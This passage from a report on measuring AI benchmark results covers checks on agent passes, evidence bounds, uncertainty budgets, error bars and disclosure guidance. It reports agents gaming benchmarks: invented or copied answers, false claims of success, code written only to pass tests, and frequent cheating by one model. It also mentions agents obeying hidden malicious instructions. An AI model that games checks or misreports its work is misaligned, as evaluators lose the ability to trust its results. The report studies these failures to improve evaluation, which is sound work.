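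The failures also need different remedies, such as a better question when an answer was copied and more runs when it was unstable. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating, which is a reason to be careful about combining such findings into a single number. Readers who disagree with a check can ignore it if the original score is kept.

### Results on two benchmarks

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long professional tasks. Scripts grade most of them against experts' reference answers. The team ran five agents on 108 of the public tasks, then had each agent repeat 50 of them five times. The agents had 84 recorded passes on those 50 tasks. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team took five agents' runs from the public leaderboard. These runs covered all 66 tasks and included 180 recorded passes.

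| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed re-grading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed the tracing of answers | 31 | 19 |
| Failed because of a false claim | 7 | 12 |
| Failed the repeats | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |
| 95% interval | 15.0% to 32.6% | 35.2% to 49.5% |

A pass can fail more than one check, so the failure counts add up to more than the number of rejected passes. Re-grading and tracing removed the most passes on Agents' Last Exam, while the repeats removed by far the most on Terminal-Bench. Many Terminal-Bench tasks require working code, so an agent has few answer values to copy or invent.

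Model judgement played a fairly small part in the rejections. Re-grading and repeats alone rejected 50 of the 65 passes that failed the checks on Agents' Last Exam (77%) and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench (87%). If someone who didn't trust GPT-5.5 ignored the other two checks, 34 of 84 passes (40%) would survive on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of 180 (50%) on Terminal-Bench. A model did sort the grader's conditions, so Sediqin and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe these rejections as free of model judgement, but the model's three votes were unanimous on 94.1% of the conditions.

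### What the 22.6% depends on

Requiring a pass to clear four checks at once lowers the rate. On Agents' Last Exam, 60%, 63%, 92% and 76% of passes cleared the individual checks, and 22.6% cleared all four. If the checks were independent, about 26% would clear all four, which is not far from the measured figure. Adding a fifth check could only lower that figure further, so 22.6% can't be taken as the share of passes that are genuine.

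Some passes failed because evidence was missing. Of the 34 passes that failed re-grading, 10 came from tasks whose grader can't run offline, and the software couldn't reach a verdict on another. Leaving out those 10 passes raises the result to 19 of 74, or 25.7%. Of the 31 passes that failed tracing, 9 had no verdict, usually because the software found no answer values to trace.

That leaves 23 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 16 on Terminal-Bench that the grader scored as failures the second time. Random variation in the grader doesn't explain the disagreements on Agents' Last Exam, because five re-runs on the same output gave identical verdicts on every task. Something must have differed between the original grading and the re-run, and it isn't clear which was wrong. On Terminal-Bench, none of the disagreements went the other way, from failure to pass. Undeserved passes in the original grading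 would produce that pattern, but so would an offline copy of the test environment with something missing. Sediqin and colleagues checked many of the tracing and false-claim findings by hand, but report no such check of these disagreements.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites research showing that network access, computing resources and software dependencies can all affect tests, but it reports that decisions did not change when it replayed the grading of accepted patches. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed the reference solutions of three benchmarks on four machines. It could not consistently get usable scores for 4 of 102 tasks in one benchmark and 2 of 140 in another, where the test environment lacked some dependencies. All 498 tasks in the third worked.

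Re-grading is noisier when the grader is a language model. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs. A grader from another model family scored the agents about 11.5 points higher but ranked them the same way.

A failed check doesn't prove that the agent cheated. Sediqin and colleagues label an answer "gamed" when it has no traceable computation, whatever the agent intended. An agent that worked out a number in its private reasoning and typed it in could get the same label as one that made the number up. Hand checks upheld all 63 "gamed" verdicts for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good evidence that the logs contain no computation, but they can't show what the agents intended.

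A dishonest run can still pass the check. When the team planted reference answers in clean runs, the software flagged 36 of the 38 answers planted without a source, but only 2 of the 45 written by executed code. Tracing also can't detect code written only to pass the tests. It removed none of Sol's 19 passes on Terminal-Bench, even though METR had found frequent cheating in Sol's runs.

The repeats are also a sample, so their results can vary. When the team repeated 87 tasks with Sonnet 4.6, 22 (25.3%) changed band. In a separate campaign on 50 of those tasks, 23 (46.0%) changed band. The choice of tasks can't explain this gap, because more tasks changed band among the 50 than among all 87 in the other campaign. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so conditions may also have differed between the campaigns. The discrepancy matters less for Sonnet's 15 recorded passes, which count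 towards the 22.6%, because 5 of them changed band in each campaign.

Sediqin and colleagues suggest that more repeats would give a tighter estimate, but under their rule more repeats would also make the check stricter, because ten results are less likely to all agree than five. The rule requires the repeats to agree with each other, but not with the recorded score. One of the 19 trusted passes had a recorded score of 1 but scored 0 on all five repeats. Excluding it would leave 18 trusted passes out of 84.

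### Why the results don't rank the agents

On Agents' Last Exam, 8 of Claude Opus 5's 20 passes held up (40.0%, interval 21.9% to 61.3%), compared with 1 of Gemini 3.6 Flash's 13 (7.7%, interval 1.4% to 33.3%). This gap is the widest among the ten possible pairs of agents, but chance could plausibly explain it. On Terminal-Bench, 27 of Claude Opus 5.5's 47 passes held up, compared with 2 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 19. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but the entries came from a leaderboard where each team chose its own harness and settings.

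The share of passes that survive is also a poor way to rank agents because it ignores how many tasks each agent passed. An agent that passed only one task would get 100% if that pass survived. The pooled intervals are probably too narrow, since the agents attempted the same tasks and their passes on a given task may tend to fail the same check.

Removing doubtful passes can also reorder a leaderboard without making it more accurate. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. They found that correcting the errors in the benchmark's tests reordered neighbouring agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes.

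### Bounds for results that nobody can verify

Sediqin and colleagues count a pass they can't re-grade as a failure, which treats missing evidence the same as evidence against the pass. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, distinguish the two. They write a checklist for each task, based on the benchmark's own definition of success, and compare it with the stored records. The result is an evidence pass if the records support the claimed outcome, an evidence fail if they contradict it, and unknown if they aren't enough to decide.

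Suppose an agent attempted 100 tasks, and the records confirm 60 successes and 25 failures but leave 15 undecided. The success rate is 60% if all 15 failed and 75% if all 15 succeeded:

lower bound = verified passes / all results = 60/100

upper bound = (verified passes + undecided results) / all results = 75/100

An evaluator who dropped the undecided results would report 60/85, or 71%. That estimate is fair only if the undecided runs succeeded about as often as the others. They may not have if, for example, agents that crash leave fewer records.

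The range of 60% to 75% reflects the 15% of results that the records leave undecided, so it isn't a confidence interval. Only better records can narrow it, because a test with 1,000 tasks would give an equally wide range if 15% of its results were undecided. Luck in the choice of tasks adds separate uncertainty, which would widen the range to roughly 50% to 83%.

Gao and Zhou applied the method to five agent benchmarks:

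| Benchmark | Type of task | Recorded score | Range the evidence supports | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Using phone apps | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | Doing a task while resisting attacks | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-retail | Customer service | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Using apps through code | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB | Small web tasks | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

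AndroidWorld's recorded score may be about right, but the records can't confirm it because they often omit the phone's state after the run. The tau3-retail records are enough to decide nearly every case, and the recorded score is 6 points above the top of the range because the grader accepted some runs in which a required action had failed. A reader who saw only the recorded scores would have no reason to trust AppWorld's 73.3% more than the other two. AndroidWorld's figures come from only 41 tasks, and all the ranges depend on the quality of the checklists.

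Re-grading the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam confirmed 50, contradicted 23 and left 11 undecided. The same calculation puts the share of supported passes between 60% and 73%.

*AgentEval* (2026), which builds on both studies, calls three-way labels and bounds of this kind established tools. Verifying an outcome doesn't always show how the agent reached it, so an agent that looked up the answer could count as an evidence pass. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) treats how the agent reached the outcome as a separate question.

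The records an evaluator saves largely determine how many results stay undecided. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two AI judges reviewed agents' runs with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one judge's verdicts and 13 of the other's. It also roughly halved the number of cases in which either judge detected that the benchmark had wrongly failed an agent.

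### Old results that nobody can replay

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, examined how often public records are good enough to reconstruct a past claim. They used Inspect Evals, a large public collection of evaluations for Inspect, software that the UK's AI Security Institute helps to develop. In one fixed version of the collection, they looked for the evidence behind the historical results of each of the 124 eligible evaluations. Essential evidence was missing for 110 of them (89%).

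Seven of the 110 belonged to a separate random sample of ten. In 47 of the other 103, nobody could match the code or the outputs to the version behind the claim, which was the most common obstacle. Another 35 lacked the compared models' answers to a common set of questions, and 9 lacked a complete record of a model grader's decisions. One set of 26 tasks, for example, grades an agent by running public scripts on the final state of a virtual computer, but those final states are not public.

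A new run can't replace the missing records, because it produces new answers. Even if a model scores 84% today, that doesn't show whether last year's 84% was correct. *Benchmark Factory* had this problem when re-scoring some agents' work, because it hadn't stored their code changes and had to run the models again.

The 110 cases don't show that the scores are wrong or the benchmarks defective. People mainly use Inspect Evals to run new evaluations, which need only the code and questions. Qin and Tong also searched only the collection and the public pages and files linked from it, so the evidence may exist elsewhere. Their count covers one collection at one point in time and applies a strict standard of proof.

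Bounds could make some incomplete runs usable. In one set of 78 security tasks, a Gemini model's run stopped after 42. Qin and Tong rightly refuse to count the other 36 as failures or to leave them out. If someone published the results of the 42, readers could bound the full score by counting the missing tasks first as all failures and then as all successes. The range would be 46 percentage points wide, but a model that scored outside it on the same tasks would clearly be better or worse.

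### One set of outcomes, two rankings

Complete records may still not settle a claim, because people can count the same outcomes in different ways. Qin and Tong show this with AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they work with. They had already audited it, so it isn't one of the 124. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and lower is better:

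| Runs included | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs in the published results | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Only runs in which the agent completed the user's task | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |

Gemini is safer than GPT-4o-mini on the first count and less safe on the second. The first count is more relevant to someone who wants to prevent as many attacks as possible, and the second to someone worried about attacks that go unnoticed because the agent also did what the user asked. Claude is the safest model on both counts and on the three others that Qin and Tong tried, so the claim that it resisted attacks best is much better supported than any claim about the full ranking.

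Qin and Tong call both counts documented, but in their appendix they list the second as their own proposal and mark it as disputed. TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, is a clearer example because both counts come from the evaluation's own documents. With partial credit, a run by Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36.3% and an earlier run by Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.6%. When only fully completed tasks counted, Sonnet led with 5 of 34 tasks (14.7%) to Haiku's 4 (11.8%), so the reversal depends on a single task.

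Small bookkeeping rules can have the same effect. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares how four SWE-bench harnesses handle a test that times out. One counts the task as a failure, one may retry it and record a pass, and two can drop it from the total. If 5 of B's 50 failures were timeouts, B would score 80% if the harness counted them as failures, 82% if it retried them and all five passed, and 81.6% if it dropped them. None of the four harnesses reports which of these happened.

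## How to report a score with its uncertainty

An evaluator usually knows more than a reader about what could have affected a score, such as the prompt, the grader or the timeout rule. Measurement scientists share this kind of knowledge in an uncertainty budget, a table that lists each source of error, its size and how they estimated it, and combines the entries into one overall uncertainty.

### A budget for A's 84%

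Suppose the 250 questions call for written answers, which a language model grades. A's budget might look like this:

| Source of error | Standard error | How the evaluator estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 2.3 points | √(0.84 × 0.16/250) |
| Choice of prompt | 2.0 points | Six prompts on the same questions |
| Grading mistakes | 1.5 points | People re-marked 100 answers |
| Combined | 3.4 points | √(2.3² + 2.0² + 1.5²) |

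The variances of independent errors add, so the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. A's 95% interval is then 84% plus or minus 6.7 points, or 77% to 91%. The choice of questions alone gave plus or minus 4.5 points.

To estimate the prompt's effect, the evaluator tries six reasonable wordings, and A gets 201, 206, 210, 211, 214 and 218 questions right, a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Some of that spread would have appeared with a single prompt, because A's answers vary between runs. If that randomness accounts for 1.3 points, as in the earlier example, the prompt accounts for √(2.4² − 1.3²), or 2.0 points, though six prompts give only a rough estimate.

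To estimate the uncertainty from the grader, people re-mark a random 100 of A's 250 answers and disagree with the grader on four. It was too lenient on two and too strict on two, so the score needs no correction, but the mistakes among the other 150 answers may not cancel out. The standard error of the grader's average mistake is √(0.04/100), or 2.0 points. Multiplying by √(1 − 100/250), to account for sampling from a finite set, reduces it to 1.5 points. If the grader had been too lenient all four times, the evaluator should first have subtracted about 4 points from the score, because the budget covers only the uncertainty that remains after such corrections.

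An evaluator can sometimes put limits on an error without having data on it. Suppose the company hosting the model might have shifted the score by up to 2 points either way. The convention is to treat every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. Including it would raise the total standard error only from 3.4 to 3.6 points, because errors are squared before they are added, which makes small ones count for little.

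The budget also helps an evaluator decide what to improve. Having people check every answer would remove the grading error and narrow A's interval to plus or minus 6.0. Publishing the average score across the six prompts would narrow it to plus or minus 5.2, and the evaluator already has those runs.

Run-to-run noise has no separate line because A answered each question once, so the first entry already includes it. Adding a line for it would count it twice and widen the interval to plus or minus 7.1.

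The entries also depend on the target quantity. If the evaluator only wants to know how A does with one particular prompt, the prompt entry is zero.

A possible leak doesn't belong in the sum, because combining errors this way treats each one as equally likely to raise or lower the score, and a leak raises it. Including the leak would extend the interval upward as well as downward, as if A might be better than its score. It is clearer to report two results: if no questions leaked, 84% plus or minus 6.7, and if a fifth of the questions leaked, 80% plus or minus 7.4 on the 200 clean ones. A misleading benchmark name can't be expressed in points, so the evaluator has to describe the problem in words.

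A's lead over B needs its own uncertainty budget, which readers can't calculate from the two models' separate budgets. If a change of prompt helps or hurts both models equally, its effect cancels in the difference. If prompts affect the two models independently, the prompt entry in the budget for the lead grows to 2.8 points, and A's lead becomes 4 points plus or minus about 7, before counting grading mistakes.

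### Three versions of the same result

Instead of "A scored 84%", a report can give the score and its uncertainty in one sentence: "A scored 84% on 250 questions (95% interval 77% to 91%, allowing for the choice of questions, the prompt and grading mistakes)." It should state what the interval allows for, because 79.5% to 88.5% is also a correct 95% interval for this run, but allows only for the choice of questions.

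The full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted conclusion | A answers most written medical questions of this kind correctly |
| Result | 84% (210 of 250), 95% interval 77% to 91% |
| Target quantity | Accuracy on questions written by the same process, averaged over reasonable prompts |
| Settings | Model version and test date, harness version, exact prompt, temperature, output limit, no tools, one answer per question |
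| Error budget | Questions 2.3, prompt 2.0, grading 1.5, combined 3.4 points |
| Checks done | No reply reached the output limit; people re-marked 100 answers |
| Checks not done | Nobody searched for leaked questions or compared the results with clinical work |
| Trust level | Moderate for questions of this kind, low for use on a ward |

The permitted conclusion comes first because many readers will stop there. It doesn't mention B because this record contains no comparison. An evaluator has most reason to leave out the line for checks not done, but without it readers can't tell whether a search for leaks found nothing or was never done.

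### Error bars

Many charts of AI scores have error bars that extend one standard error each way, a range that captures the true score only about 68% of the time. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo argues that readers mistake these bars for near-certain limits.

Suppose a third model, C, scores 78% on a test of the same size. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between A and C is 6 points plus or minus 6.9, which includes zero. Standard-error bars would still make A look clearly better, because they cover 81.7% to 86.3% for A and 75.4% to 80.6% for C, whereas 95% intervals for the two scores would overlap.

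Longer bars can instead make a real difference between models look like luck. Arawjo notes that when two 95% intervals of equal length just touch, equally good models would show a gap that large by luck only about 0.6% of the time. For bars of one standard error, the figure is 16%. Bars of 1.39 standard errors bring the figure to the conventional 5%, so they suit a chart meant only for comparing models, but they are too short to show the uncertainty in a single score.

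Even experienced researchers find error bars hard to interpret. In 2005, Belia and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a graph until two averages with error bars were just significantly different at the 5% level. From 473 responses, they concluded that many researchers didn't properly distinguish standard-error bars from confidence intervals, and that many ignored whether the two averages came from the same subjects.

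That second mistake matters for A and B because they answered the same questions, and none of these rules about touching bars works for paired results. A chart avoids the problem if it plots the 4-point difference with its paired interval and a line at zero.

Bars also encourage people to treat everything inside them as possible and everything outside as impossible. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), in which readers drew more accurate conclusions from plots that faded at the edges. He proposes a version for AI scores that is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval. For A, the three intervals would end 6.7, 8.8 and 11.2 points from the score. This design seems sensible, but Correll and Gleicher tested a different fade, so their results don't show how well readers would do with this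 one.

### Tied ranks

A leaderboard can print a range of ranks for each model. The top of the range is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, and the bottom is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. Here are four models on tests of 250 questions, treating their errors as independent:

| Model | Score | Usual rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
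| A | 84% | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 80% | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 78% | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 74% | 4 | 2 to 4 |

The only clear difference is between A and D. Shared ranks such as "joint first" can't show this, because A ties with B and B ties with D, but A beats D.

Leaderboards with many models need wider intervals because more pairs will look different by chance. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would still look different at the 95% level.

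### What official guidance asks evaluators to disclose

NIST released the initial public draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It was apparently still a draft in early December. The last of its three parts covers how to analyse and report results, and a companion report, AI 800-3, offers statistical models for this.

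According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, that part asks evaluators to analyse uncertainty statistically, share the details and data of the evaluation, and qualify their claims. It also asks them to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. The draft lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

The draft names two sources of random variation, the model's changing answers and the choice of items. It warns that prompt format and the test environment may add error that the statistical analysis doesn't cover. An evaluator who followed this advice with A could report plus or minus 4.5 points and mention the prompt in a caveat. With five more runs, the evaluator could replace the caveat with a number, which is much more useful to a reader.

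The Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to ask for the variation on each task. They also want reports to include the worst outcomes, since a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count as equal failures in an average. They add that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone, so a claim should include the intended use.

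The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance is more definite about intervals. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department ISED, says that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". It asks evaluators to disclose at least:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to
- what they measured and how, including the prompt and version of any model grader and how far people checked its marks
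- the version and settings of the model they tested
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any conflicts of interest, such as ties to the model's developer

In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. That interval matches Wilson's method; the ordinary formula gives 76% to 90%.

ISED slightly misdescribes the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. The second score would also vary by chance, so it would fall inside the first test's interval only about 83% of the time. To predict the second score, the evaluator should multiply the margin by √2.

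ISED also says that a model with 87 right may be no better than one with 83 because their intervals overlap. The conclusion is correct for these numbers, but the reasoning is wrong, because overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal. If both models answered the same 100 questions, the strongest possible evidence for the leader would be that only four questions separated them and it got all four right. If the models were equally good, one of them would get all four such questions right one time in eight by chance.

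The Canadian guidance also recommends withholding some material, mainly dangerous technical content, working attack methods, and a large part of the test questions, which could otherwise leak into training data. Evaluators can still describe how they built and validated a secret test. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need to know about specific weaknesses.

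Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, produced *Best Practice* (2026). It builds on NIST's draft and recommends that evaluators check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record would show, for example, whether an evaluator had tried ten prompts and published the best one. Interpreting results is outside the document's scope, so it is more useful for running a test than for wording a claim.

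### Standards for particular risks

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes the most detailed checklist, but it covers only reports on how well a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. Developers can use it while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to judge one.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard's checklist to three developers' reports from spring 2025. All three reports came out before the standard, so the comparison can show gaps in reporting but not whether developers will follow the checklist.

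NIST has since turned to uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people do something they would otherwise struggle to do. In November 2026 it published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and it is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

### What developers and evaluators publish

Error bars became more common in 2026, but the labels were often poor. These are examples from Arawjo's post:

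| Organisation | What it showed | How it labelled the error |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Accuracy of a mathematics system | Plus or minus a standard error |
| Anthropic | Error bars on benchmark scores | "Computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" |
| Scale AI | A plus-or-minus figure | "Range" on the full leaderboard, otherwise no label |
| Epoch AI | Standard-error bars | Labelled in only two views of the data |
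| METR | 95% intervals for time horizons | Labelled when the reader hovers over a point |

Arawjo objects that it is unclear from Anthropic's label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. The words "within problems" are a bigger concern, because they may mean that Anthropic resampled only the repeated attempts at each problem. If so, the bars omit the variation that comes from the choice of problems. With five runs of each question, A's standard error would be 0.6 points calculated that way, compared with 2.0 when it includes the choice of questions.

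Two results from autumn 2026 were also incomplete. ARC Prize reported the harness and reasoning effort behind each of GPT-6 Astra's scores, which is more detail than most readers get, but it published no repeat runs.

The other result came from Scale AI, which developed a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with NIST's AI centre, recently renamed CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models generally scored about 50% on the 600 questions and the best scored 67%, but it gives no intervals. The 67% has a margin of error of about 3.8 points from the choice of questions alone.

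*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined 101,955 published results for 5,816 models in one database and checked which settings were reported with them. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a basic rerun, such as the temperature or the output limit. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, outsiders supplied on average 16.6% of the settings needed for a rerun, and developers supplied none.

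The true gap may be smaller. The database draws on leaderboards, evaluation software output and volunteer contributions, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentioned only in a footnote to its own report. The typical benchmark may also have more than the reported 10.7% of the recommended documentation (three of 28 fields). Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database, so the typical benchmark probably scored low partly because it lacked one.

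Outside checks on scores were also rare, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Reuel and colleagues could compare scores for the same measure from several organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the differences may be noise. Still, disagreement on this scale is a good reason to include settings in an uncertainty budget.

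### Will readers use it?

A full record helps only if people read it. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations, and everyone in a policy role said that people like them have little time and need clear takeaways. The team's software therefore opens with a plain-language summary of what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. When a setting is missing, the software displays a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." One participant said it saved a huge amount of time.

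So far this shows that readers want short labels, but not whether the labels improve their decisions. Reuel and colleagues have yet to test the software systematically with users. But the full record can be worthwhile even if most readers never open it. If B's record showed that 15 replies had reached the output limit, one careful reader could spot the problem and warn everyone else. The extra work for the evaluator is a stronger objection, since earlier forms and checklists never caught on widely. Reuel and colleagues try to reduce that work by filling in their records automatically from existing sources.

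An interval can also make a result look more reliable than it is. A's 77% to 91% seems to cover all the uncertainty, although nobody searched for leaked questions. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly labeled but covered only one way of counting cheating. This is a reason to print what an interval covers right beside it, and to include the most serious missing check in the short version as well as the full record. If a leak is a real possibility, "84%, but nobody has checked for leaked questions" is a better short label than "84%, plus or minus 6.7".

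Developers may also fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. The experiments compared bare numbers on subjects such as immigration and global warming with versions that stated the uncertainty in words or figures. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

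This favours printing "77% to 91%" for A over a vague remark that the score is uncertain. It also suggests that a verbal trust level may reduce readers' trust in a developer more than an interval does. That isn't necessarily bad, because readers should trust a score less when the evidence for it is weak.

However, the experiments concerned public facts, while a company publishing a benchmark score usually has competitors. If A's developer reports 77% to 91% in a table that lists B at 80% with no interval, readers may conclude that only A's score is uncertain. A's developer would be at less of a disadvantage if the table's publisher required an interval for every model.
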